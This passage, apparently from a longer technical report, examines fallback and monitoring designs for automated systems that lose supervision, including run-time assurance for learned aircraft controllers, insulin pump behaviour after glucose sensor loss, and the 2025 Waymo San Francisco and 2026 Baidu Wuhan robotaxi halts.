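The Fire Scout's controller was programmed rather than learned. Engineers had written the procedure it failed to follow, so they could trace the faulty logic and correct it. The correction did not make the radio more dependable. Defense One's *Fire Scouts in theater outshine test performances* (2011) reports that the Pentagon's test office still described the aircraft's data links as fragile in June 2011. Navy officials replied that the aircraft were performing well on deployment.

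### Bounding a learned pilot with ASTM F3269

ASTM International's standard F3269 describes how to use run-time assurance to limit what a system such as a neural network can do when it flies an aircraft, since engineers usually can't fix a neural network by correcting one faulty line of code. ASTM first issued the standard in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and extended it in 2021 to aircraft systems generally.

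The standard uses the term "complex function" for the part that engineers cannot fully verify, which may be a neural network or a very complicated hand-written program. As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor and a switch can pass control to a verified fallback, which the standard calls a recovery function. An aircraft may have several recovery functions, such as one that climbs away from terrain and another that ends the flight. An input manager checks the data that the monitor depends on.

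Engineers must verify the monitor, switch, input handling and recovery functions to a level that matches the risk, while the complex function can have weaker evidence. They must also show that the switch happens early enough, allowing for every delay in sensing and computing. The aviation authority must still accept a compliant design before the aircraft can fly.

On an aircraft with a learned controller, the watchdog can trigger the lost-link procedure as one of the recovery functions. The Fire Scout incident shows why the watchdog and the procedure need the strictest verification. If The Register's account is right, the fault was in the switch to the fallback, and no improvement to the main controller would have prevented it.

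### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tested learned controllers on a full-size fighter in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and run experimental flight software. Developers loaded their agents into the X-62A in early December 2022 and tested them on several flights over a few days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Less than three years earlier, the agents had been flying only simulated F-16s.

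DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period. The number of lines changed is a poor guide to how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining can alter every weight in a neural network without changing any code.

None of these flights tested a lost link, because safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could disconnect the agents at any time. The programme reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks. In those later tests, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a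 second apart. No supervisor on the ground could have assessed the situation and intervened in that time, and a pilot on board would have struggled to do so.

The aircraft also has a faster layer of protection, a "safety trip" system that monitors the flight and disconnects the experimental software if the aircraft exceeds set limits. Control then returns to the safety pilot and the F-16's established flight controls. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said this design let the team update agents from flight data and fly the new versions within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

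In effect, the approval rested mainly on the trip system and the pilots, which stayed the same when the agents changed. The reasoning is the same as in F3269. It makes retraining quick but covers only changes to the agents. A change to the trip system or its limits would undermine the basis for flying the next agent and would need separate verification. The method also depends on a pilot taking over after a trip. An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic recovery function instead, and if its link had also failed, that function would have to complete the flight.

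### Frozen models and approval after retraining

Civil aviation has no finished set of rules for certifying learned controllers. EASA's main guidance is a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. It divides applications into level 1, where the system assists a person, level 2, where it works in a team with a person, and level 3, where it acts with much greater autonomy. The paper gives detailed guidance only for levels 1 and 2.

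In November 2025, EASA began to turn this guidance into regulatory material when it opened a proposal, NPA 2025-07, for public comment. The proposal also covers levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a further proposal to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. A neural network that assists a pilot could fit this framework, but one that flies a drone alone after the link fails would belong to level 3.

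Industry is writing a companion standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324. It sets out a development process for aeronautical products that contain machine learning, including how engineers should specify and check training data and show that the trained model still behaves correctly on the aircraft's computer. After several years of work, the standard was still a draft in 2025 and concentrated on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Fighter agents like those in the X-62A learn largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results in simulation, so their developers would need further guidance.

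EASA's concept paper and the draft standard both assume that training ends before approval and that the model's weights do not change in service. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. The European guidance does not cover the retraining in the Neural Simplex Architecture, where a network learns while the fallback is in control and then takes over again.

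An operator can still collect data in service and use it for training on the ground. Suppose a drone's landing network fails to recognise a wet runway and the drone diverts. Engineers could add images of wet runways to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the verification. They would then submit the new version as a design change before installing it across the fleet.

How much outside approval this needs depends on the change. European certification rules class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and an approved design organisation may be able to approve a minor change under its own authority. Major changes go to EASA. Engineers can often judge the effect of changing a bracket or a wiring loom from the drawing. But a small addition to a network's training data can alter its output on images unrelated to wet runways, so engineers may have to repeat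 much of the testing to find out whether the change is minor.

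## Insulin pumps that lose their glucose sensor

An insulin pump has no setting that is always safe to fall back on, because both too much insulin and too little can harm a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much can lower blood sugar enough to cause unconsciousness. Too little lets acids called ketones build up, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a medical emergency. The software that sets the doses therefore needs a plan for losing its glucose sensor.

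### The sensor, the algorithm and the pump

Automated insulin delivery links a continuous glucose monitor, a dosing algorithm and an insulin pump in a feedback loop. The monitor, worn on the skin, measures glucose in the fluid beneath it and sends readings by Bluetooth. The algorithm uses recent readings to calculate a dose, usually every five minutes, and the pump delivers rapid-acting insulin through a small tube under the skin. That insulin affects later readings. Basal insulin is the steady background supply, and a bolus is a larger dose that covers a meal or corrects a high reading.

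Glucose readings stop for ordinary reasons, such as the failed or expired sensors, failed transmitters and Bluetooth problems listed in Beta Bionics' guide for clinicians, *iLet Bionic Pancreas System* (2024). The company's *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* tells users to expect brief disconnections and to wear the pump and sensor on the same side of the body.

When an insulin pump loses its glucose sensor, its algorithm no longer receives the readings it uses as input. The glucose alarms depend on the same readings, so the user also loses the main means of supervising the algorithm. The user still has some oversight, since they can look at the pump, prick a finger to test their blood, or inject insulin by hand.

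### Which systems learn

Among current systems, the iLet comes closest to a learned controller. Engineers wrote its formulas, but the doses come from the user's data. It starts with only the user's body weight, then learns a background dose for each of the 288 five-minute steps in a day and separate doses for breakfast, lunch and dinner. The neural-network pump that Phan and colleagues retrained existed only in simulation.

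Beta Bionics restricts what the iLet can learn from. At the usual glucose target, a meal dose adapts only if glucose was no higher than 200 mg/dL both when the user announced the meal and four hours later. A higher value may mean that the tube has failed, and the algorithm would then be learning from insulin that never reached the body. Without the sensor, learning practically stops, because finger-prick values affect the current dose but don't change the stored doses unless the user enters at least 70 in 24 hours, about one every 20 minutes.

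Other systems adapt less. ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes care specialists, compared the main pumps in July of that year. The Omnipod 5 recalculates its basal rate from the user's total daily insulin at each change of the Pod, its disposable pump. The MiniMed 780G does so every day at midnight.

Tandem's Control-IQ uses fixed thresholds to adjust the basal rates that the user and clinician have programmed. Cambridge University Hospitals tells patients that the system keeps the programmed rate while predicted glucose is between 6.3 and 8.9 mmol/L (about 113 to 160 mg/dL), raises the rate when predicted glucose is higher, and lowers it when predicted glucose is lower.

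### Dosing without readings

The systems also differ in what they do when readings stop, as ADCES and Beta Bionics describe:

| System | Dosing without sensor data | Time limit | Return to full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLet | Learned basal doses, announced meals, and corrections based on finger-prick values | 72 hours, or 48 in the first week, then no insulin at all | Automatic when a sensor reading arrives |
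| Omnipod 5 | A basal rate set by the algorithm | None; it never switches itself to manual mode | Automatic when readings return |
| MiniMed 780G | A basal rate set by the algorithm, then programmed rates | A countdown, unless the user enters a finger-prick value | After the countdown expires, only once the user enters a finger-prick value |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Programmed basal rates | None; this is ordinary pump therapy | Automatic when readings return |

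The Omnipod and Tandem pumps switch to fallback operation after 20 minutes without sensor data. According to an older Omnipod 5 user guide archived by FCC.report, the app's home screen then shows the word "Limited".

Tandem's fallback uses rates that people chose, so it is independent of the algorithm it replaces, as in the Simplex architecture. The iLet's fallback still depends on its algorithm, because it repeats doses that the algorithm learned from the previous seven days of sensor data. If the user was ill that week and needed more insulin than usual, the stored doses may be too high after recovery, and without readings the pump cannot detect falling glucose. The Omnipod combines the two approaches. Its algorithm sets the rate, but according to an FDA summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics, the user receives no more than the preprogrammed basal dose.

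### The iLet's deadlines

The iLet continues automated dosing without a sensor only while the user keeps entering finger-prick glucose values. After the first week, it requests one every four hours. An alarm sounds every five minutes until the user enters a value, though acknowledging the alarm silences it for 30 minutes. If the user enters nothing within four hours of the request, the pump stops all insulin. A finger-prick value will restart insulin delivery until the 72-hour limit, after which the pump needs a sensor reading.

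During the first week, requests come hourly and the user has one hour to respond. An unanswered request at 11.30 pm would stop insulin delivery at 12.30 am, but the iLet delays any suspension due between midnight and 4 am until 4 am, unless the 48-hour limit has run out. Experienced users don't have this protection, so if one sleeps through a request at 11 pm, insulin stops at 3 am.

The effect of the insulin already in the body then wears off quickly. The iLet assumes that insulin in the blood peaks 65 minutes after a dose. In a simple absorption model with that peak, the fraction of a dose still active after t minutes is

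(1 + t/65) × e^(−t/65).

This gives 76 per cent after one hour, 45 per cent after two and 12 per cent after four. A user who wakes at 7 am would have little left from the last dose at 3 am. People who inject insulin usually take a long-acting kind once or twice a day, and that would still be working. The iLet uses only rapid-acting insulin. Beta Bionics warns that a malfunction can therefore lead to ketoacidosis.

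A deadline forces somebody to deal with the missing sensor before three days of unsupervised dosing become a week. But once the pump stops, the user is unsafe unless they act. The iLet has no programmed rates to revert to, so it displays the user's recent daily and meal doses, which they can use to work out injections. Beta Bionics acknowledges that users may get out of the habit of choosing their own doses, so they may be least practised at it when the pump stops.

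### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a device category for these algorithms in December 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) places them in class II, the middle tier of risk, provided manufacturers meet a list of special controls (21 CFR 862.1356).

One of these controls requires the manufacturer to document measures that maintain safe therapy when communication with a connected device "is interrupted, lost, or re-established after an interruption". The manufacturer must also show through testing that the system correctly handles and logs critical events during an interruption, such as dose commands, malfunctions and blocked tubes.

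Suppose the algorithm commands 2 units and the link to the pump fails before the pump confirms delivery. If the algorithm treats a delivered dose as undelivered, it may command the dose again, and if it treats an undelivered dose as delivered, the user misses those 2 units. The rule requires a stored record of commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms, acknowledgements, and every loss or return of a connection. Investigators can also use this record to work out which device failed.

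The rule for algorithms sets no time limit and requires no particular fallback. A separate rule for the connected pumps, quoted in Innolitics' *iLet ACE Pump*, gives "reverting to a pre-programmed, safe drug delivery rate" as an example. FDA reviewers decide whether each manufacturer's measures are appropriate, so they can accept both a pump that continues indefinitely and one that stops after 72 hours. The FDA rule covers the return of the signal as well as its loss, as IEC 60204-1 does for factory machines, but it does not forbid an automatic restart.

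FDA reviewers assessed the return to automation after a dropout and the iLet's daily adaptation before sale, and they do not approve each instance. A manufacturer that significantly changes the algorithm needs a new clearance, unless the FDA has approved a plan for the change in advance. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5, obtained a new clearance in December 2025 after 176 days, according to a copy from Innolitics (2025). The update added a lower glucose target and changed an alert so that users could stay in automated mode after acknowledging it. A simulated trial compared the new target with real-world results at the old one, but the clearance summary describes no separate trial of the changed alert.

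### A two-day test and a recall

Beta Bionics reports a direct test of the iLet's fallback. During a 13-week trial of 440 people, 54 participants ran the pump on finger-prick values for a median of 49.5 hours. None had severe low blood sugar, ketoacidosis or another serious adverse event. Low readings were about as frequent as with the sensor. High readings were generally more common than with the sensor, but no worse than before the trial.

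This test is good evidence that the fallback works for attentive users over two days. It is weaker evidence about rare harms, because seeing no serious events among 54 people is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of about 5 per cent per outage. Participants entered a median of nine values on the first day and ten on the second, more than the six that requests every four hours would produce, so the test does not show what happens to people who miss alarms. It also did not cover the full three days that the iLet permits, and was not designed to test the return to sensor-based dosing.

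A long outage can hide other faults too. In the same trial, the infusion set (the tube and its fitting on the skin) failed at a rate of about 1.3 per cent a day. Over a 72-hour outage, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.987³ ≈ 3.8 per cent,

or roughly one in 26. With a working sensor, an alarm sounds once glucose has exceeded 300 mg/dL for 90 minutes. Without one, the pump may still detect a blockage, but insulin leaking onto the skin could go unnoticed until the next finger-prick. A child in a follow-up study of 46 young people developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed, although Beta Bionics does not link that case to a lost sensor.

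Software defects can also put users into fallback needlessly. *iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a Consumer Alerts Tracker page that republishes FDA data, describes a recall of iLet software versions 1.4.2 and 1.4.3. When used with the Dexcom G7 sensor, these versions could delay readings and then switch to dosing without the sensor, possibly until the user replaced it. The pump would still give basal and meal doses, but it would not correct high glucose or reduce insulin for low glucose unless the user entered a blood glucose reading. The FDA put the recall in class II, its middle category, and the notice lists severe high blood sugar among the potential harms. A fallback that is acceptable during an occasional outage may be much less acceptable if a defect keeps triggering it.

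### Why dosing resumes without a reset

A stopped robot arm can wait safely for the deliberate reset and start that factory rules normally require. An insulin pump user's glucose keeps changing during such a wait, and the user cannot move away from the hazard. If the user is asleep, a mandatory reset could leave them on the fallback until morning, even if the sensor-guided algorithm would immediately have cut off insulin because glucose was falling.

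Earlier doses also stay active through the interruption. If the pump gives 6 units for a meal at 10 pm and readings return at midnight, the absorption model estimates that about 2.7 units are still active. An algorithm that restarted without a record of those units could give too much insulin for a high reading. The iLet counts the insulin remaining from earlier boluses, including those it gave during the outage. This count matters because the iLet limits each five-minute dose to 3 units when it has sensor data but has no hard limit on the total over a longer period, so twelve maximum doses would add up to 36 units in an hour.

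Sensor loss nearly meets the conditions for automatic hand-back that apply to other controllers. The returning reading restores the missing input, the stored doses have barely changed, and the fallback can take over again if the signal drops. The main exception is insulin that the pump did not deliver. If a user injects a rapid-acting dose after the iLet stops but leaves the pump connected, the next sensor reading will restart dosing, and the algorithm will not account for the injection. Beta Bionics tells users to disconnect the pump whenever they switch to backup treatment, so safety depends on the user remembering to do so.

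A returning signal may also be inaccurate. Beta Bionics tells users who are making their own treatment decisions to confirm FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus readings with a finger-prick during the sensor's first 12 hours, yet any sensor value will restart the iLet's automated dosing. After its countdown expires, the MiniMed 780G instead requires the user to enter a blood glucose value before automation resumes. This provides an independent measurement, but if the user is asleep, automation stays off until they wake and take it.

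Manufacturers do require a deliberate act by the user for some other faults. When the iLet detects a blocked tube, it suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm, because fresh glucose readings would not show that the tube was clear. If the Omnipod 5 has suspended insulin for a long time, it enters its limited mode and prompts the user to check their blood glucose. Full automation resumes only after the user clears the alarm. The sensor may still be transmitting normally in that case, but the user needs to check its readings.

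## Robotaxi fleets that stopped in traffic: San Francisco and Wuhan

Unlike an insulin pump, a robotaxi can safely stop and wait when it loses its overseers. One stopped car is usually a minor nuisance, but every car in a fleet runs similar software and relies on the same remote staff and networks, so many can stop in the road together. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. Published accounts of both halts mostly cover how the cars were supervised, with little about their trained driving software.

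### The blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but some waited at junctions for a remote worker to confirm that they could go.

Waymo gave a timeline six weeks later in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. According to Waymo (2026), signals began to fail at about noon, and the cars handled the failures for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo started recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm.

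Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people retrieved the rest. Waymo notes that the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. Three weeks earlier, the company had refused to give the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

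The city's records are less complete but describe the effects on other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying one by 41 minutes. The agency believes it undercounted the incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

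Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension prevented new trips, but cars already on the road still had to reach a parking space or depot, and many had to cross more dark junctions on the way.

Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5.14 pm the city sent an ambulance, which came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5.28 pm and again at 5.55 pm to ask when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters heading for the burning substation also had to move a Waymo before other units could get through.

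Firefighters normally try hand signals first, then speak to Waymo through the car's external microphone. If Waymo can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls to the firefighters. Each step takes crew away from the emergency, and speaking to Waymo requires someone there to answer.

On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers had already called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor texted it.

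Accounts differ on whether the cars also lost their mobile connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the 5G network failed, and that most then pulled over and parked. In its filing, Waymo blames slow answers from overloaded staff and does not mention a network failure. Nearly all the stopped cars later drove on by themselves, so slow answers are a better explanation than a lasting loss of connection, though some cars may have had both problems.

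CBS News also reports that 63 cars stopped in intersections. If over 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on, at most 63 ended in a retrieval. The 63 may therefore be the number of retrievals, which included cars parked out of the way of traffic.

### How a cautious check overloaded the staff

Waymo introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. The check worked during smaller outages, but a simple calculation shows how it could fail as the fleet grew.

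Suppose each car asks for confirmation once every 20 minutes while driving in a blackout. Each answer takes a remote worker one minute, and 35 workers are available. A fleet of 100 cars sends about five requests a minute, which five workers can handle.

A fleet of 800 cars could send 40 requests a minute, but the workers can answer only 35. Cars then accumulate at junctions until so many are standing still that the others send only 35 requests a minute. If N cars are standing, then

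(800 − N) ÷ 20 = 35,

so N = 100. At 35 answers a minute, each car waits 100 ÷ 35, or nearly three minutes.

If each answer takes 90 seconds instead, the workers can give only about 23 a minute. The number of standing cars rises to about 333, and each waits more than 14 minutes. Answers could well take longer in a real blackout, because the stopped cars make the junctions more confusing. These invented figures show how a modest increase in workload can turn short waits into a citywide obstruction.

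At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News. If the 7,000 crossings were spread evenly between noon and 11 pm, there were about 11 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a one-minute answer, 11 workers could have kept up, so the average workload doesn't explain the backlog. Requests may have come in bursts, answers may have taken several minutes, or the system may have distributed requests badly.

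Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considers the last of these in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has noticed that companies across the industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many for the staff, and he suggests that this could create much longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He also raises the possibility that remote workers did reply but the cars rejected their advice. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

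A watchdog on the connection would not have detected this overload, but a car could also limit how long it waits for an answer. After that, it would treat its oversight as lost and look for somewhere to pull over. This would clear the junctions but use up kerb space, and if the limit were too short, ordinary delays would end many trips needlessly.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two changes made by the end of January 2026. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they need.

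The alert addresses the 55-minute delay between the surge in requests and the suspension of service, while the regional marker addresses the overload. In the example with 800 cars and one-minute answers, halving the requests would leave about 20 cars stopped at any time, each for about a minute.

But with fewer confirmations, the driving software makes more decisions alone. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that it can do this, but Waymo has not separated the crossings a person confirmed from those the car made without help. That breakdown would be the most useful evidence for relaxing the check.

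At the March hearing, Sam Cooper of Waymo accepted that the company had performed badly on 20 December. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo now keeps a communication line open with the city during large events and plans to update its training for first responders.

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the agency's current rulemaking should address. San Francisco disagrees and wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, exercises with city agencies to test them, and updates as the fleet grows. It also wants the location and duration of each stop, which Waymo treats as confidential. Without this information, the city can't check whether a plan would have kept cars away from a fire station or an evacuation route.

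Philip Koopman told Reuters (via Cyprus Mail) that regulators should demand proof that a fleet can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. Both want companies to meet additional permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. The queue calculation supports this proposal, because a check that causes no trouble in a fleet of 100 cars can fail in a fleet of 800 even if each car behaves the same.

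### Gridlock in July and floods in November

Waymo's cars caused more obstructions in San Francisco in 2026, but blackouts did not cause the two most widely reported ones, so these do not directly test the changes made for blackouts.

On 4 July, Waymo cars got stuck in holiday gridlock, and some stayed there until their batteries ran out, according to Clark (2026), *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*. A stationary electric car still has to power its computers and sensors, so it can't wait indefinitely for an answer. If its battery runs out, it also needs a tow truck. A few weeks later, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state transportation secretary to ask for new standards, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*.

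On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of the Bay Area. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. According to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record's online incident register, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 am. The service was still paused at 3 pm.

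Taking cars off the road before a storm improves on the December response because it limits how many can get stuck. But this depends on a forecast, which isn't available for a substation fire or an earthquake.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the US magazine Fast Company, reports that the San Francisco mayor's office now thinks robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions but fail in unusual ones. The city uses geofences (electronic boundaries) to keep them away from large events. By then Waymo had more than 4,000 cars, up from about 2,500 at the time of the blackout.

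### The halt in Wuhan

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. Its largest fleet, in Wuhan, has more than 1,000 driverless cars, according to Singh in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

At about 8.57 pm on Tuesday 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars that had stopped moving. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of cars stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. Early the next morning, the police said that a "system failure" appeared to be the cause, that all passengers had left the cars safely and that nobody was injured.

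A traffic police officer said that 100 or more cars had stopped, in a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. A later Chinese report gives 80 to 100. Either figure is a small part of the Wuhan fleet, but it is unclear whether the fault affected all of the cars on the road that evening or only some, because the number on the road is not known.

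One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang (2026) that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). Customer service did not answer, and the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of heavy traffic nearby. The trip normally takes 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

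A screen in another passenger's car displayed a message that the driving system had a fault and help would come in five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, offered a refund and let the passenger leave. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, repeats this account from the newspaper Red Star News. A third passenger said the system hung up each time he pressed the emergency button, and he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

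### The unpublished cause and the reported collisions

A lost connection is the most likely explanation. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many cars stopping together pointed to a breakdown in communication with Baidu's central systems rather than a fault in the driving software. The messages to passengers suggest the same.

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) a hundred days after the halt, presented this explanation as established. It says the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped them where they were, but it names no investigator or document as the source. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised on 2 April to publish the findings, but neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by late July. FintecDaily still described it as undisclosed on 5 September.

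According to Lu, his car pulled off the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. If he is right about the order of events, the car could still drive and had been waiting for an instruction or a connection. One passenger's account can't establish that the same was true of the other cars.

If the cars did lose their connection, the halt in Wuhan involved a more direct loss of oversight than the one in San Francisco. It would also be an example of one network failure stopping many vehicles at almost the same time.

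Reports also differ on collisions. Wang mentions online videos of cars that had been hit from behind, and 凤凰网 refers to several rear-end collisions caused by drivers who could not avoid the stopped cars. Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions, but only in a summary that the site labels as AI-generated. The police statement reported no injuries but did not deny that there were collisions, so it could be consistent with the other reports if the impacts were minor. No investigation has been published, so the number of collisions is unknown.

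### Restarting after one day and after four months

Waymo resumed service in San Francisco on the Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still off. Baidu took about four months to restart, and did so in only part of Wuhan.

| | Waymo in San Francisco | Baidu in Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The company blamed a backlog of requests | Undisclosed as of early September |
| Service returned | The next day | After about four months, in three districts |
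| Corrections | Fleet-wide updates announced after the restart | Undisclosed |
| Outside review | State regulators looked into the event after the restart | A national review of the industry finished in late June |

Waymo's restart relied mainly on the return of power, which removed the immediate problem but didn't fix the weakness in the confirmation check. The city notes that outages and stoppages continued on the following days. Waymo could reasonably have resumed with fewer cars until the updates were ready, since the queue depends heavily on the size of the fleet.

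Accounts conflict about what Baidu did on the first day. Customer service told Wang that operations had resumed, but FintecDaily reports that it confirmed a citywide suspension on 1 April. The suspension evidently took effect, because hundreds of cars came off the streets.

Chinese authorities then suspended new robotaxi licences across the industry in April, ordered a safety review and stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times and based on unnamed sources, says that the review finished in late June and that some cities had gradually started issuing permits again by 23 July. One of the first permits went to Momenta, a competitor of Baidu, for trials in Shenzhen.

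Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could book rides in the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). These districts are away from the busiest central streets. FintecDaily found that users could complete trips in the Economic Development Zone, but in Caidian they waited a long time and no car accepted their booking.

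Restarting in easier conditions makes sense when engineers still doubt a correction, and the US Navy planned to do this by returning the Fire Scout to flight at a remote range. But the Navy had also said that engineers must find the fault and validate new software. In Wuhan, neither Baidu nor the authorities have published what the company had to demonstrate. Outsiders can see that the restart was cautious, but they can't tell whether the cars would now respond differently to a lost connection.

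A draft national standard suggests what the authorities may expect. It would make safety requirements for automated driving systems mandatory in China, and 凤凰网 reports that officials finished the version for approval on 16 June. If communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, a car's own system would have to respond safely without passing the problem to a remote worker. 凤凰网 infers that Baidu must prove it can do this before the city will trust it again, but does not report that anyone made this a condition of the restart.

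The four-month halt took hundreds of cars out of service, and the freeze affected companies that had no part in the incident. An industry-wide review is easier to justify if other fleets depend on remote systems in the same way, which the unpublished findings might have shown.

### Does stopping in the lane count as safe?

Both halts revived a dispute over what should count as a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the engineering body SAE International's standard for levels of driving automation. The 2021 edition describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Its notes allow the car to stop within its current path or to leave the traffic lane before stopping.

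A level 4 car must be able to reach this condition without help from a person, while a level 3 car may ask a human to take over. The definition therefore affects how companies classify their cars as well as how the cars stop.

Smith has argued for four years that J3016 needs a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. He would classify a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote help. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably more accurate. He also regrets that "minimal risk condition" may soon be renamed "mitigated risk condition", which would suggest an even weaker requirement.

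Smith's comparison with a human driver is sensible but hard to apply. A person might also stop at a dark junction full of crossing traffic, but probably not for ten minutes. A workable rule would need to specify how long a car may wait and what it must do afterwards.

The best argument for stopping in the lane is that pulling over can be more dangerous. A car with failed cameras might hit a cyclist while trying to reach the kerb, and braking gently in its own path requires far less information. There may also be no space at the kerb, or no hard shoulder on a bridge. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily described the stops in Wuhan as a protective response that a safety self-check had probably triggered.

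The danger of a car stopped in traffic depends largely on the speed of the vehicles behind it. Suppose a following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The driver needs about 18 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 75 metres from 80 km/h, so a stationary car just beyond a bend on an elevated road is much more dangerous than one on a slow city street.

The argument is also much weaker when the car's sensors and steering still work. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that its cars' sensors had failed. In the CBS News report, Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, said that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one. He concluded that less human involvement would be safer. That follows only if the software makes good decisions on its own at dark junctions, but a car may be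 able to park safely even when it cannot be trusted to cross a junction. Zhu also thinks the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over.

Another problem is that J3016 defines the minimal risk condition by the risk of a crash. The Waymo that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes may have had little chance of being hit, so its stop could satisfy the definition while putting a patient at risk. A minimum standard would have to cover obstruction as well as collisions, for instance by requiring a car that can still drive to keep junctions and emergency routes clear.

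Some of the cars that stopped in San Francisco were waiting for permission to continue their trips, so those stops may not have been minimal risk conditions. Unless a standard limits that wait, a car might never begin the manoeuvre for ending its trip, however well designed the manoeuvre is.

### United Nations rules

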